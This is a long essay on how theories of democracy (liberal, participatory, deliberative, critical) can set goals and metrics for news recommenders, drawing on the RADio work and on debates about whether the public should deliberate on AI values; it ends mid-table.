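Some theories of democracy have fairly precise implications for what a recommender or chatbot should show. They can give the system an aim without settling who may choose that aim, or whether citizens should deliberate about the system itself. A director general could impose an admirable democratic aim on a broadcaster without consulting anybody, and readers could vote freely for a front page full of celebrity gossip.

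In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a media law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, set out the liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical models of democracy, which scholars often use in discussing the media. In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller, Helberger and colleagues worked out how a recommender would behave under each model and how to measure whether it did. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues then put the measurements on a single scale in *RADio* (2022), and an extended version of *RADio* (2024) looked more closely at how to use them.

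### Four models, four front pages

Under the liberal model of democracy, individual freedom comes first. Citizens know best what they need, and they have to do fairly little beyond reacting to what politicians do. A news recommender built on this model matches each reader's interests and her preferred style and level of difficulty. It must also tell everyone about prominent issues, especially around elections. Otherwise, a reader may freely choose to see nothing but cat videos, celebrity news or sport.

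According to the extended *RADio*, most recommenders already resemble the liberal model, although their designers didn't set out to follow it. The resemblance is partly superficial. The bus commuter who clicks on a story about a divorce but asks for timetables isn't obviously exercising her autonomy when she clicks, so a system that learns only from clicks may fail by liberal standards too.

Under the participatory model, people use their freedom to further the common good, and they must not ignore politics because the community depends on them. Readers should see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles. The sports fan and a retired accountant would both see coverage of the council's plan to close care homes, but she might get a short explainer and he might get a long analysis of the budget. The recommender gives political views space in proportion to their support in society,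 and it favours an empathetic style that makes readers feel able to take part.

In the deliberative model, citizens form and revise their opinions by hearing opposing arguments, so counting everyone's initial preferences is not enough. A deliberative recommender focuses on the main topics of public debate and gives the different views on each topic equal space, in calm, impartial language and with plenty of background. Supporters and opponents of the closures would get equal space even if four in five residents opposed them.

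Critical theorists argue that insisting on polite, rational discussion favours people who have learned to talk that way and hides conflicts and inequalities that a democracy ought to face. A recommender based on this view pushes readers towards marginalised voices and includes anger, provocation and stories from everyday life. Its lead story might be a care assistant's furious account of how the council treats residents. It should still exclude hate speech and conspiracy theories, because critical theorists regard people who disagree as adversaries rather than enemies.

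### What deliberation requires of journalists

Deliberative philosophers, of whom Jürgen Habermas is the best known, expect journalists to actively improve public debate, which takes more than a balanced list of links. Journalists should first pick the issues that citizens have to decide together, such as the care homes rather than the celebrity's divorce.

They should then help readers understand the issue, which includes understanding one another. A reader needs to know why the council is short of money and what else it could cut. She also needs to understand why someone would support the closures and why a resident's family finds the plan frightening, even if she agrees with neither.

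Finally, journalists should test the arguments and supply good ones that nobody has made. If a councillor says the closures are unavoidable, a reporter who believes in sticking to the facts can write that he said so and that the opposition disagreed. A deliberative reporter would find out whether the council had costed any alternatives and tell readers whether the claim is justified. Unlike a partisan reporter, she doesn't aim to help one side win. Her job is also wider than that of a watchdog, who mainly looks for misconduct by the powerful. She can't treat profit as a goal for its own sake, although her newspaper needs money to survive.

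The last of these duties is the most controversial, because a reader who supports the closures may well see the testing as bias. Deliberative theorists reply that journalists should criticise only on grounds that any reasonable citizen could accept, whatever her party or religion. This standard helps with a false claim about costs, but it helps less with a dispute about how much taxpayers owe to frail people, because reasonable citizens differ on that.

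A recommender can only choose among existing articles. If no reporter has examined the councillor's claim, no ranking formula can supply that scrutiny. A chatbot could raise the objection, but then whoever writes its instructions would have to decide which arguments deserve a challenge.

### Turning the models into measurements

*Recommenders with a mission* proposes five measures:

- **Calibration** compares the topics and difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before.
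- **Fragmentation** compares the stories that different readers get. Two articles about the same event count as the same story.
- **Activation** records how emotional the language is, on the theory that strong feelings move people to act.
- **Representation** compares the shares of different political views in the recommendations with a target.
- **Alternative voices** records how often people from minority groups appear.

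*RADio* expresses each measure as a divergence, a number between 0 and 1 for how far two sets of shares differ. A calibration score of 0 means that the recommendations match the reader's history perfectly. The required scores differ by model, and a dash means that a model has no particular requirement.

| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
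| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflects society | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A high fragmentation score is good under the liberal model because it shows that readers are pursuing their own interests, but it is a problem under the participatory and deliberative models, since people who have read about different events will struggle to have a shared discussion. The text of *Recommenders with a mission* also calls for low fragmentation under the critical model, so that society as a whole notices imbalances of power, but the paper's table of targets leaves that entry blank.

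### A worked example

Suppose the available news quotes two political camps 50/50, but the recommendations quote them 80/20. *RADio* measures the difference between these splits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

First, average the two sets of shares, which gives 65/35. Second, measure how far each set lies from that average, by multiplying each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average share and adding the results:

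Available news: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) ≈ 0.068

Recommendations: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.078

The third step is to average these two numbers, which gives about 0.073 bits. The result can range from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no overlap. *RADio* reports the square root, about 0.27, because it behaves like an ordinary distance. Vrijenhoek and colleagues considered a simpler measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but swapping the two sets of shares changes its result, and it has no upper limit.

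The calculation so far ignores the order of the list, although readers are much more likely to notice the first story than the tenth. *RADio* therefore weights each story by 1 divided by its rank, so the second story counts half as much as the first and the fifth counts a fifth as much. If four stories in a list of five quote one camp and one quotes the other, the list meets an editor's promise of "one story in five" for the second camp, whatever the order. But if that camp's story is at the top, the camp gets 44 per cent of the weight and the divergence from 50/50 is only 0.05. If the story is at the bottom, the camp gets 9 per cent and the divergence is 0.40.

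When the available news is split 50/50, the participatory, deliberative and critical targets for representation are the same. A participatory recommender should copy the split, a deliberative one should aim for equality, and a critical one should reverse the split, which leaves it at 50/50. A score of 0.27 would be a fault under all three. The targets differ when the available news is uneven. If it quotes a dominant camp and a weaker one 80/20, the targets become 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. If rank is ignored, three possible lists would then diverge from those targets as follows, with 0 as the ideal.

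| The list quotes the two camps | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 50/50 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20/80 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |

Each list is perfect under one model and wrong under the other two.

This table follows the older method, from *Recommenders with a mission*, which changes the target to suit the model of democracy. *RADio* instead compares every list with the available news and tells critical newsrooms to look for a high score. That can mislead them badly, because the score doesn't show the direction of the difference. If the available news is split 80/20 between two camps, a list that gives the weaker camp half the space scores 0.27, while a list that leaves it out scores 0.33. A critical newsroom that chose the list with the higher score would exclude the people it meant to help, so the older method is safer here.

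### Where the numbers fall short

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measures on data from a million users of Microsoft's MSN News, collected over six weeks in autumn 2019. They compared four recommenders that predict clicks, one that ranks stories by popularity, and one that picks at random.

| Measure | Click-predicting recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
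| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Random selection scored highest on every measure, including the three that a critical newsroom wants high. This mainly shows that a list can differ from the available news by accident, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't advise anyone to publish at random. They do suggest that the click-predicting recommenders would suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims, since these had lower fragmentation and activation than random selection. That seems generous, because at a fragmentation score of 0.88 two readers still get mostly different stories, far from a shared public agenda. The extended version of the paper drops this example.

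The labels behind the scores are also rough. To find alternative voices, the software looked for people named in an article and counted anyone it couldn't link to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. By that test, the acquitted teacher and the car dealer are both minority voices, but a famous disability campaigner is not. *Recommenders with a mission* also acknowledges that a mention may be negative. The recommender could raise its score for alternative voices by promoting the story of the teacher's arrest.

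The measure of activation has a similar weakness. The software measured how strong the feeling in an article was but ignored whether it was positive or negative, so an ecstatic restaurant review could count as more activating than a sober report on neglect in care homes. To measure representation, it counted mentions of politicians and parties, and treated two neighbouring left-wing parties as no more alike than the far left and the far right.

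Even where the labels are reliable, the designer's choices affect the result. In the extended *RADio*, the same recommendations have an average calibration of around 0.6 when the researchers use broad topics such as sport, and around 0.8 when they use narrower ones such as baseball. The extended version also warns that a newsroom could adopt such measures as an empty gesture, and that outsiders could learn to game them.

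Measures that compare a recommended list with the available news cannot detect a slant in that news. If the regional paper's reporters quote only councillors, a recommender that reproduces this pattern will get a perfect participatory score. The extended version suggests an outside benchmark, such as competitors' coverage or official figures on the parties in government. But those benchmarks would also leave out residents who have no party and whom no newspaper has interviewed.

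Other researchers have built on this work. *D-RDW* (2025) sets a target value for each measure and ranks recommenders by how close they come to those targets, which at least makes a newsroom state its aims before it sees the results. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) adds framing, the aspect of an issue that an article emphasises. One report on the care homes might treat the closures as a matter of public money and another as a matter of family life, even if both quote the same two councillors. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses the democratic models earlier, when the software picks the articles it will later rank. The paper also concedes that no finite set of measures can fully capture democratic ideals.

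### Measuring a common experience

Researchers on music recommendation have instead based a measure on the principles of public service media. These principles include universality, which includes giving a whole society some experiences in common, and diversity, which includes giving minorities a presence in the wider culture. Their measure, commonality, describes how far a system makes an entire population familiar with kinds of content chosen by editors, such as music from a neglected tradition.

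The average listener's chance of getting to know some music doesn't measure the chance that all listeners get to know it. Suppose two listeners each have a 90 per cent chance of getting to know some Welsh-language music and a third has no chance. The average is 60 per cent, but the probability that all three get to know it is zero. If each had a 60 per cent chance, the average would be the same, but the probability for all three would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. A broadcaster that wants a common culture should therefore prefer the equal chances.

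Commonality also differs from low fragmentation. A news site could achieve low fragmentation by showing everyone the same story about a celebrity's divorce, but commonality counts only content that editors have decided people should share. Commonality fits the participatory model best. A defender of the liberal model might reasonably ask why a listener who dislikes folk songs should hear any.

However, people can share an experience without knowing it. Most apps present each recommendation as a personal choice, so a listener doesn't know that her neighbours heard the same song. A news site could easily mark the stories it shows to everyone. The researchers developed commonality for music and other culture, so a newsroom would have to decide for itself which stories a whole region ought to know about.

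### Trials with readers

All these measures describe what a system offers. Researchers have run few experiments on whether readers then become more tolerant, better informed or more active.

In an early study using a purpose-built news app, recommendations designed for diversity served readers about as well as those based on their preferences. Readers who received the diverse recommendations also tended to be more tolerant of opposing views, especially if they were politically conservative.

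A later experiment found much less. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2025), in *It ain't easy*, randomly varied two of the five measures, activation and alternative voices. Their 715 participants saw articles with either more or less activating language and a low, medium or high share of alternative voices, with roughly 120 people for each of the six versions. Bruns (2024), in *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, reports from a conference talk that the participants were in the Netherlands and the articles were about a proposed law on transgender people. Participants explored the articles in a test app and then voted on the issue.

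The researchers measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups, and political participation. After adjusting for people's backgrounds and existing attitudes, they found that the different versions had at best very small effects. The more extreme versions may also have made readers less satisfied. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* quotes Mattis and colleagues as finding "limited appetite for extreme versions" of recommenders built on critical ideals.

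One session on one topic is a weak test of a news diet, because a newspaper influences its readers over years and people may already have had firm views on the transgender law. Bruns also reports from the talk that positive and negative effects may have cancelled each other out, or that readers may have thought less of the more diverse articles. The experiment tested the two measures most closely tied to the critical model, so it provides little evidence about whether a shared agenda or equal space for opposing views would work.

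Theories of democracy differ on which outcomes matter. A participatory theorist would be pleased if more people took part in politics. A deliberative theorist has no reason to want support for the law to rise or fall, provided people have considered the arguments. Critical theorists might say that transgender people deserve a hearing in a debate about their own lives even if no reader changes her mind. The small effects are disappointing for anyone who hoped a better recommender would produce better citizens, but they don't refute a theory in which the hearing matters for its own sake.

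The Flemish experiment in *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* is more worrying for the deliberative model. It tested single news items and found that a one-sided article moved readers towards its view. When an item contained several viewpoints, readers mainly considered the ones they already agreed with. Adding people and viewpoints didn't make the item more credible to them either. A recommender could therefore give both sides of the care-home dispute exactly half the space and score a perfect 0 for representation, while supporters and opponents each mainly considered their own side. *Democratizing News Recommenders* acknowledges the same risk. Its recommender has so far been tested only on stored data from MSN News, so nobody knows how readers would respond to it.

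Evidence from social media is mixed too. In one trial, posts that appealed across political divides improved some social outcomes but did not change users' news knowledge or their empathy for the other side, and users reported more negative experiences. In September 2025, *Leveraging Media Frames* still described the evidence that diverse recommendations encourage democratic participation as limited. A newsroom that adopts one of the four models will rely mainly on the argument for it, and should probably test the effects on its own readers over months rather than minutes.

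### Which democracy?

All four models would presumably require the paper to report the council's plan accurately, and even a liberal recommender should show the plan to everyone just before a council election. Their other requirements differ, and no single front page can meet them all. Between elections, a liberal recommender may leave the plan out of the sports fan's feed, but a participatory one must include it. A deliberative recommender gives the two sides equal space and uses a measured tone, while a critical one leads with the care assistant's anger.

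A newsroom could mix the models. *RADio* describes a hypothetical large site with a small section called "A different perspective", run on critical principles. Sites that put top news above personalised stories already roughly combine two of the models. Mixing is sensible, but someone has to decide how much space each model gets. Under *RADio*'s weighting, a story in tenth place counts a tenth as much as the lead, so a critical section at the foot of the page wouldn't challenge the status quo much.

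Different organisations could also follow different models. A campaigning magazine might follow the critical model and a sports site the liberal one, and a country may be better off with plenty of both. A public broadcaster has less freedom to choose, because everybody pays for it. Its remit may rule out some models but often leaves more than one. The BBC's duty of impartiality resembles equal treatment in the deliberative model, while its duty to reflect the whole of the UK seems closer to proportional space in the participatory model.

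Supporters of each model can criticise the others by appealing to democratic values. Liberals appeal to freedom when they object that the other three models treat adults as pupils, while critical theorists appeal to equality when they object that equal time for calm arguments isn't equal treatment if some people have never had a platform. If an editor promises only that the paper's recommender will "serve democracy", the engineers still don't know whether fragmentation should be high or low.

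Vrijenhoek and colleagues hold that no model of democracy is inherently better than the others and leave the choice to the media organisation. *Recommenders with a mission* recommends that it decide in discussion with the editorial team. The extended *RADio* adds technical staff, managers and the business side to that discussion, but doesn't mention readers or other citizens. A newsroom could therefore follow its steps and choose a theory of how people should govern themselves without consulting the public.

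## Why do some theorists want the public to deliberate on the values?

Deliberative theorists think a newsroom shouldn't choose a model of democracy on other people's behalf, however good the model is. They want public deliberation, in which members of the public hear evidence, exchange reasons and weigh a shared question before they judge it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A public-interest institution acts in the name of a whole public, whose members disagree about what it should do.
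2. No group's values bind everybody else merely because that group holds them.
3. Whoever chooses the institution's values therefore owes the people who disagree reasons that they could accept.
4. People find out which reasons others could accept by testing them in discussion.

A newspaper owner who never promised to represent anyone can reject step 1, but a broadcaster that most households have to pay for can't easily do so. Step 2 applies to majorities as well as to editors and engineers. If 60 per cent of listeners want more sport, the other 40 per cent can still ask why that should decide what they hear. Step 3 doesn't require listeners to agree with a decision. Theorists call a decision legitimate when even a listener who thinks it mistaken can see good reason to accept it.

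Step 4 is the most controversial, because an editor could try to work out alone what other people could accept. She would probably miss some of their objections. The acquitted teacher's complaint about the recommender, for example, is easy to understand but may not occur to anyone who has never met a person in his position.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that people deserve a hearing even if it doesn't lead to better decisions, because it treats them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants didn't think the algorithm fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after trying other divisions and discussing them, even though 80 per cent of the groups kept the original division. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants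 may simply have discovered that the original division was the best available.

### Forst's two tests

The German philosopher Rainer Forst uses two tests, reciprocity and generality, to tell which reasons others could accept. In *The Rule of Reasons*, Forst (2001) presents his account as an alternative to liberal and communitarian models of deliberative democracy.

Reciprocity means that a person may not claim something she would refuse to grant others. It also means that she may not assume others share her values or interests, and then claim to speak for them or in the name of some higher value. Generality means that she may not leave anybody out of the group to whom she owes a justification.

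Suppose one listener wants a public broadcaster's news recommender to show every user, in the week before an election, where each party stands, arguing that everyone has to live with the result. Another wants it to put Christmas on everybody's page and leave out other religions' festivals, arguing that ordinary people don't care about them.

| Test | Election claim | Festival claim |
|---|---|---|
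| Would she grant others what she asks for? | Yes, every party gets the same treatment | No, she wants coverage for her own festival only |
| Does her reason avoid assuming that others share her values? | Yes, the result affects people whatever they believe | No, she assumes that "ordinary people" share her interests |
| Does she owe everyone a justification, on her own account? | Yes, including people who never vote | No, religious minorities don't count |

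The election claim passes both tests and the festival claim fails both. Whether a demand passes often depends on the reason behind it. A listener who wants less celebrity news because she thinks serious news is better for people assumes, as Reith did, that her view of a good life holds for everyone. If she wants less of it on the day of a council election because people's votes affect their neighbours, she has a reason that a fan of celebrity news could accept.

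*Public deliberation and the justification of public service media* (Moss and Edwards, 2024) applies the tests to the purposes of British broadcasters, drawing on discussions in a 2020 online assembly. Informing the public passes most easily, since anybody can benefit from reliable news. Stimulating learning is harder to justify, because somebody has to decide what counts as educational. Reflecting the UK's cultural identity fails if broadcasters treat one group's way of life as the nation's. Moss and Edwards conclude that broadcasters can keep this purpose but must interpret it in a way that others can share.

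They call the result "mutual justifiability" and contrast it with unanimity. Discussion removes claims that nobody could justify to the rest, but people may still disagree about how to rank the claims that remain. Forst leaves that ranking to democratic politics, which usually means a majority decision. He expects the losers to accept the decision more readily if they can see that the winning reasons had wide support after scrutiny and didn't depend on treating anyone as less than equal.

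### Why a vote may not settle it

Relevance to the individual, a diversity of views and a shared agenda could all pass Forst's tests. A broadcaster would then have three respectable aims for one recommender, and might put them to a vote. Suppose its listeners fall into three equal groups, with R for relevance, D for diversity and S for a shared agenda:

- Group 1: R > D > S
- Group 2: D > S > R
- Group 3: S > R > D

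This is Condorcet's paradox again. Relevance beats diversity, diversity beats a shared agenda, and a shared agenda beats relevance, each by two to one. Whoever arranges the voting therefore has a lot of power. If the broadcaster holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, it can get any result it likes by choosing which two options go first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
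|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity or shared agenda | Diversity | Diversity or relevance | Relevance |
| Relevance or shared agenda | Shared agenda | Shared agenda or diversity | Diversity |
| Relevance or diversity | Relevance | Relevance or shared agenda | Shared agenda |

Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins, so a manager who wants relevance to win only has to leave it out of that vote. This works even when everyone votes honestly.

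In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. He showed that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are, and also meet three conditions that seem reasonable. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking should agree. The group's order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person should get her way regardless of what everyone else thinks.

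A points system, for example, breaks the condition about pairs. In one such system, each person's first choice gets two points and their second choice gets one. If three people rank R > D > S and two rank D > S > R, diversity (D) beats relevance (R) by 7 points to 6. If the two then change their ranking to D > R > S, relevance wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether relevance is better than diversity.

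The political scientist William Riker thought that results like Arrow's made it hard to say that a vote expresses the will of the people. But Arrow's proof concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, while a broadcaster needs a rule that works only for the rankings its public holds. Several researchers have found that majority preferences rarely run in circles in practice, though others dispute this. Discussion might make such circles rarer by changing people's rankings.

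The political theorist Christian List points out that people don't need to agree completely to remove the circle. It is enough if they all place the options along the same line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. In the example, the line could run from the most personal page to the most common one: relevance, diversity, shared agenda. Groups 1 and 2 already fit it. Group 3 doesn't, because it likes a shared agenda best but ranks relevance, at the far end, above diversity, in the middle. If discussion persuaded group 3 to rank S > D > R, diversity would beat both of the others by two to one, even though the three groups would still have different favourites.

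In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls, the work of the American political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues. Organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and questions to competing experts. They then repeat the interview. In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) says the aim is for people to meet as moral equals, exchange reasons and remain open to changing their minds.

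The researchers took 13 issues on which participants had ranked at least three options. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings, and measured the share of rankings that fitted it before and after the discussions.

| How familiar the issues were | Issues | Average change in the share that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | +14 percentage points |
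| Moderate (broader goals for electricity supply) | 3 | +12 points |
| High (such as the British monarchy) | 3 | −1 point |

List and colleagues suggest that participants had already discussed the familiar issues a good deal before they arrived. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end and by 5 points among the rest, so people probably weren't just copying politicians they liked. Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues.

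None of the polls was about the media or AI, but the purpose of a recommender resembles the issues on which discussion helped, because few people have spent much time arguing about it. The closest match may be the goals for electricity supply, where people had to rank aims such as low cost, a clean environment and reliable supply that fell along no obvious line. The study measured how well rankings fitted a line, and a closer fit makes circles less likely but doesn't rule them out. Participants may also take their line from the briefing material. If it presents the choice as personal against common, someone who cares mainly about accuracy has no place on that line.

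### Who belongs to the public?

Step 1 and Forst's generality test both depend on knowing who the public is. Suppose a British public broadcaster runs a news service in Hausa and uses a recommender to select stories for listeners in northern Nigeria. A woman in Kano relies on the service during an election, while a man in Leeds who has never heard of it pays the licence fee.

If the public consists of British citizens, or of people who pay the fee, he has a say and she has none. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so she has a much better claim than he does. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended this principle in 2007 but identified a problem with it. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. The choice of which stories should lead in Kano hardly affects the man in Leeds, but he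 has a good deal at stake if the broadcaster might close the Hausa service and spend the money on local radio in Yorkshire. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could give nearly everyone in the world a say on nearly everything.

Citizenship is an easier test to apply, and citizens can vote out a government that mismanages a broadcaster, but it leaves out foreign residents who pay the licence fee. Counting fee payers would include them, but one licence covers a whole household, and people who have given up television may not need one at all. It would also make the public look somewhat like customers. Another option is to count only the people an institution can compel. That would include the man in Leeds, whom the law can make pay, but not the woman in Kano, who is free to switch off, even though she has little real choice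 if she has no other reliable source of news.

It seems sensible to have different groups consider different questions. British citizens and fee-payers could decide whether to fund a Hausa service, and its listeners could deliberate on what its recommender should favour. But the two questions will sometimes overlap. Fee-payers might agree to fund the service only if it promotes Britain, and listeners could then fairly say that nobody had given them a reason they could accept for that condition.

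### Whose way of talking counts?

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders disputed step 4 because she doubted that discussion tests reasons fairly. Like the critical theorists, she thought that calm, general argument favours people who are practised at it, and she added that listeners take some speakers more seriously whatever they say. She pointed to research on American juries, in which men and people with higher-status jobs tended to dominate. She preferred testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that it serves the common good.

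The philosopher Iris Young shared much of this worry, but wanted to widen discussion rather than abandon it. She argued that it should include storytelling and passionate speech alongside formal argument. She also thought that people easily mistake a dominant group's experience for the norm, so oppressed groups need guaranteed representation.

Inviting people to speak may not be enough. Wielinga and Buijsman give the example of people of colour who are asked to talk about everyday slights. If they then have to prove that each one wasn't a misunderstanding, there is little point in speaking. A care assistant who told a citizens' panel how the council treats residents could face the same problem if the panel responded to every story by asking for statistics.

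Organisers can partly address this by paying people to attend, recruiting more of those who usually stay silent, and training moderators to stop anyone dominating. But in the UK assembly that Moss and Edwards studied, 35 of the 46 participants had degrees, and good moderation can't supply the views of people who aren't there. Sanders's objection is a strong reason to check who spoke and who changed their mind, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to an editorial meeting, where the staff are likely to be more alike and some manage others.

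### Conflicts that discussion can't end

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects the hope in step 3 that people who disagree can find reasons acceptable to all. She thinks some political conflicts are permanent, and that every consensus reflects who has power at the time and leaves somebody out. If a broadcaster announced that its recommender followed publicly justified values, she would say that it was disguising a political choice and making the people who lost the dispute look unreasonable.

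Mutual justifiability partly answers this, because it doesn't require consensus. Moss and Edwards say that discussion can help make differences clear before a vote. They add that where people are unequal, it may be better for them to recognise that their interests conflict than to reach a supposed agreement. The Deliberative Polls also suggest that people can organise their disagreement without giving it up.

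But some claims still fail Forst's tests, and Mouffe can ask who decided these were the right tests. Suppose a listener wants the recommender to promote what he believes is the true faith. Under the reciprocity test, he may not rely on a higher value that others don't share. He could reply that this rule favours people who keep religion out of politics.

Philosophers have raised related problems. Besch argues in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* that the test depends on an idea of what is reasonable, which leads to a vicious regress. Roughly, people need a standard of reasonableness to decide which objections count, but they also owe one another a justification of that standard. Gosepath (2001) objects in *Democracy out of Reason?* that Forst's defence of democracy relies heavily on the possibility of consensus and so neglects disagreement.

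A broadcaster could concede that its tests aren't neutral and still use them. It would have to tell the religious listener that it had rejected his reason, record his dissent and set a date to reconsider the question. He might never be satisfied, but he would know that his reason had been rejected, which he wouldn't if an engineer had quietly decided how to weigh the values.

### The people who weren't in the room

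Millions of listeners can't hold one conversation, so deliberation usually takes place in a mini-public, a small group of citizens whom organisers typically choose by lottery to reflect the population. The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports deliberative democracy but objects to letting such a group decide for everyone. She sees democracy as government both for and by the people, and argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that if a mini-public decided, everybody else would have to defer to it blindly.

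Suppose 60 per cent of listeners want the recommender to favour relevance, and so do 60 members of a mini-public of 100. After a weekend of evidence and argument, 65 members favour a shared agenda, while 60 per cent of listeners still want relevance. The members' views matched the public's when they arrived, but no longer do, because the rest of the public didn't take part in the discussion. To a listener who wasn't there, the members are now another group that, like the editors, claims to know better.

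Defenders reply that the members show what the public would think if it had time and information. This may be true, but step 3 requires reasons that people could accept, and most listeners haven't heard any. Lafont would rather use mini-publics to start a wider debate, for instance by publishing reasons that challenge majority opinion. Moss and Edwards also think no single exercise is enough. They suggest that public broadcasters could use their reach to hold a national discussion about their future, though it might be hard to interest many people in ranking weights.

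A group that only advises may have the opposite problem. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that institutions can use participation to claim legitimacy. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), participation in the governance of public-sector AI has become very good at documenting what communities say without letting it limit what institutions do. A broadcaster could reduce both problems by keeping the final decision but publicly giving reasons for its response to each recommendation, as Donders and colleagues wanted Flemish politicians to do.

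### Himmelreich's case against

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs new forms of public participation. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he makes five objections: participation is weakly justified because AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation, it duplicates existing institutions, it creates injustices by using a lot of resources, it is morally short-sighted, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

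The first two objections challenge the move from step 1 to step 3. A British public broadcaster already answers to Parliament, a regulator and the courts, and a German one also has a broadcasting council, so a recommender might not need a separate justification. Wielinga and Buijsman report the view that AI never has a pervasive effect on people's lives by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the power. They reply that social media and search engines have such effects only because of their algorithms. This reply applies less clearly to a public broadcaster, which had plenty of influence before it had a recommender. But Parliament can require impartial news without anyone voting on how much weight the recommender should give to clicks, and the existing institutions may never examine that weighting.

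Himmelreich argues that the people with most reason to take part are often the least able to, because they lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" (quoted by Wielinga and Buijsman). Wielinga and Buijsman accept that this is a serious problem, and recommend paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who can't take part. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and could match the effort to the risk. A broadcaster wouldn't need an assembly to decide how its app displays the weather. The public wouldn't have to set technical parameters either. Citizens could decide that news of a plan to close care homes must reach everyone in the area, and engineers could work out which settings achieve this.

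The remaining objections could easily arise in a newsroom. A panel that spends a weekend discussing the recommender may never ask whether the money would do more good if it paid for another local reporter. Deliberation is also a poor substitute for a correction when someone needs one quickly, as the acquitted teacher does, who needs the newspaper to fix the arrest story this week.

Himmelreich would instead improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions. For a broadcaster, this might mean a regulator with the staff and legal power to inspect its recommendation system. *Power to the People?* agrees that some values are better settled through democratic institutions and laws. By contrast, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common sceptical arguments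 as misconceptions, though they allow that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich's proposal would probably do more than an annual assembly to stop a broadcaster breaking its promises. But the regulator would still have to work out what a good recommender would favour, and the public could help with that.

### Values the public already has

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson, who studies innovation policy, recommends that the search for shared values build on what the policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls public values. These are goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even if they disagree about how to achieve them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 per cent supported principles such as freedom of speech and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and the protection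 of minority interests. Such values are already present in constitutions, court decisions and regulations. Public dismay at fake medicines and polluted air, for example, helped create the American agencies that regulate them.

This gives some reason to doubt step 4. If generations of argument, legislation and compromise have already tested a value, a hundred strangers may not add much by testing it again over a weekend. This may also apply to the values in a broadcaster's charter, which is a product of the same kind of politics.

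Nelson is partly a critic of deliberation, but he also calls for much more support for it, because people's opinions about a new technology change quickly as they learn, while the values behind those opinions tend to last. He recognises that everyone supports fairness in the abstract and that liberty and equality can conflict. A survey in which 90 per cent of people endorse both liberty and equality doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

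Existing values can also preserve old exclusions. A British charter written a century ago might have called Christianity a public value, and most people might have agreed, but religious minorities could still have rejected it under Forst's tests. Nelson accepts that public values change, and expects communities to revise them through experiment and argument. A broadcaster could ask a citizens' panel to spend the first morning of a weekend challenging anything in its charter that seems out of date, and most of the weekend discussing stories where two of the charter's purposes would lead to different front pages.

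## What has happened when citizens deliberated on media and AI?

Citizens have deliberated on the media and on AI, but rarely on both together. The five cases in the table differ in subject and size, and none required citizens to decide what a newsroom's recommender should favour.

| Deliberation | People | How organisers found them | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK online assembly, 2020 | 46 | University recruitment service | Media |
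| Lapland Forest Jury, 2022 | 33 | Random selection | Neither |
| German forum on disinformation, 2024 | 120 | Lottery | Media |
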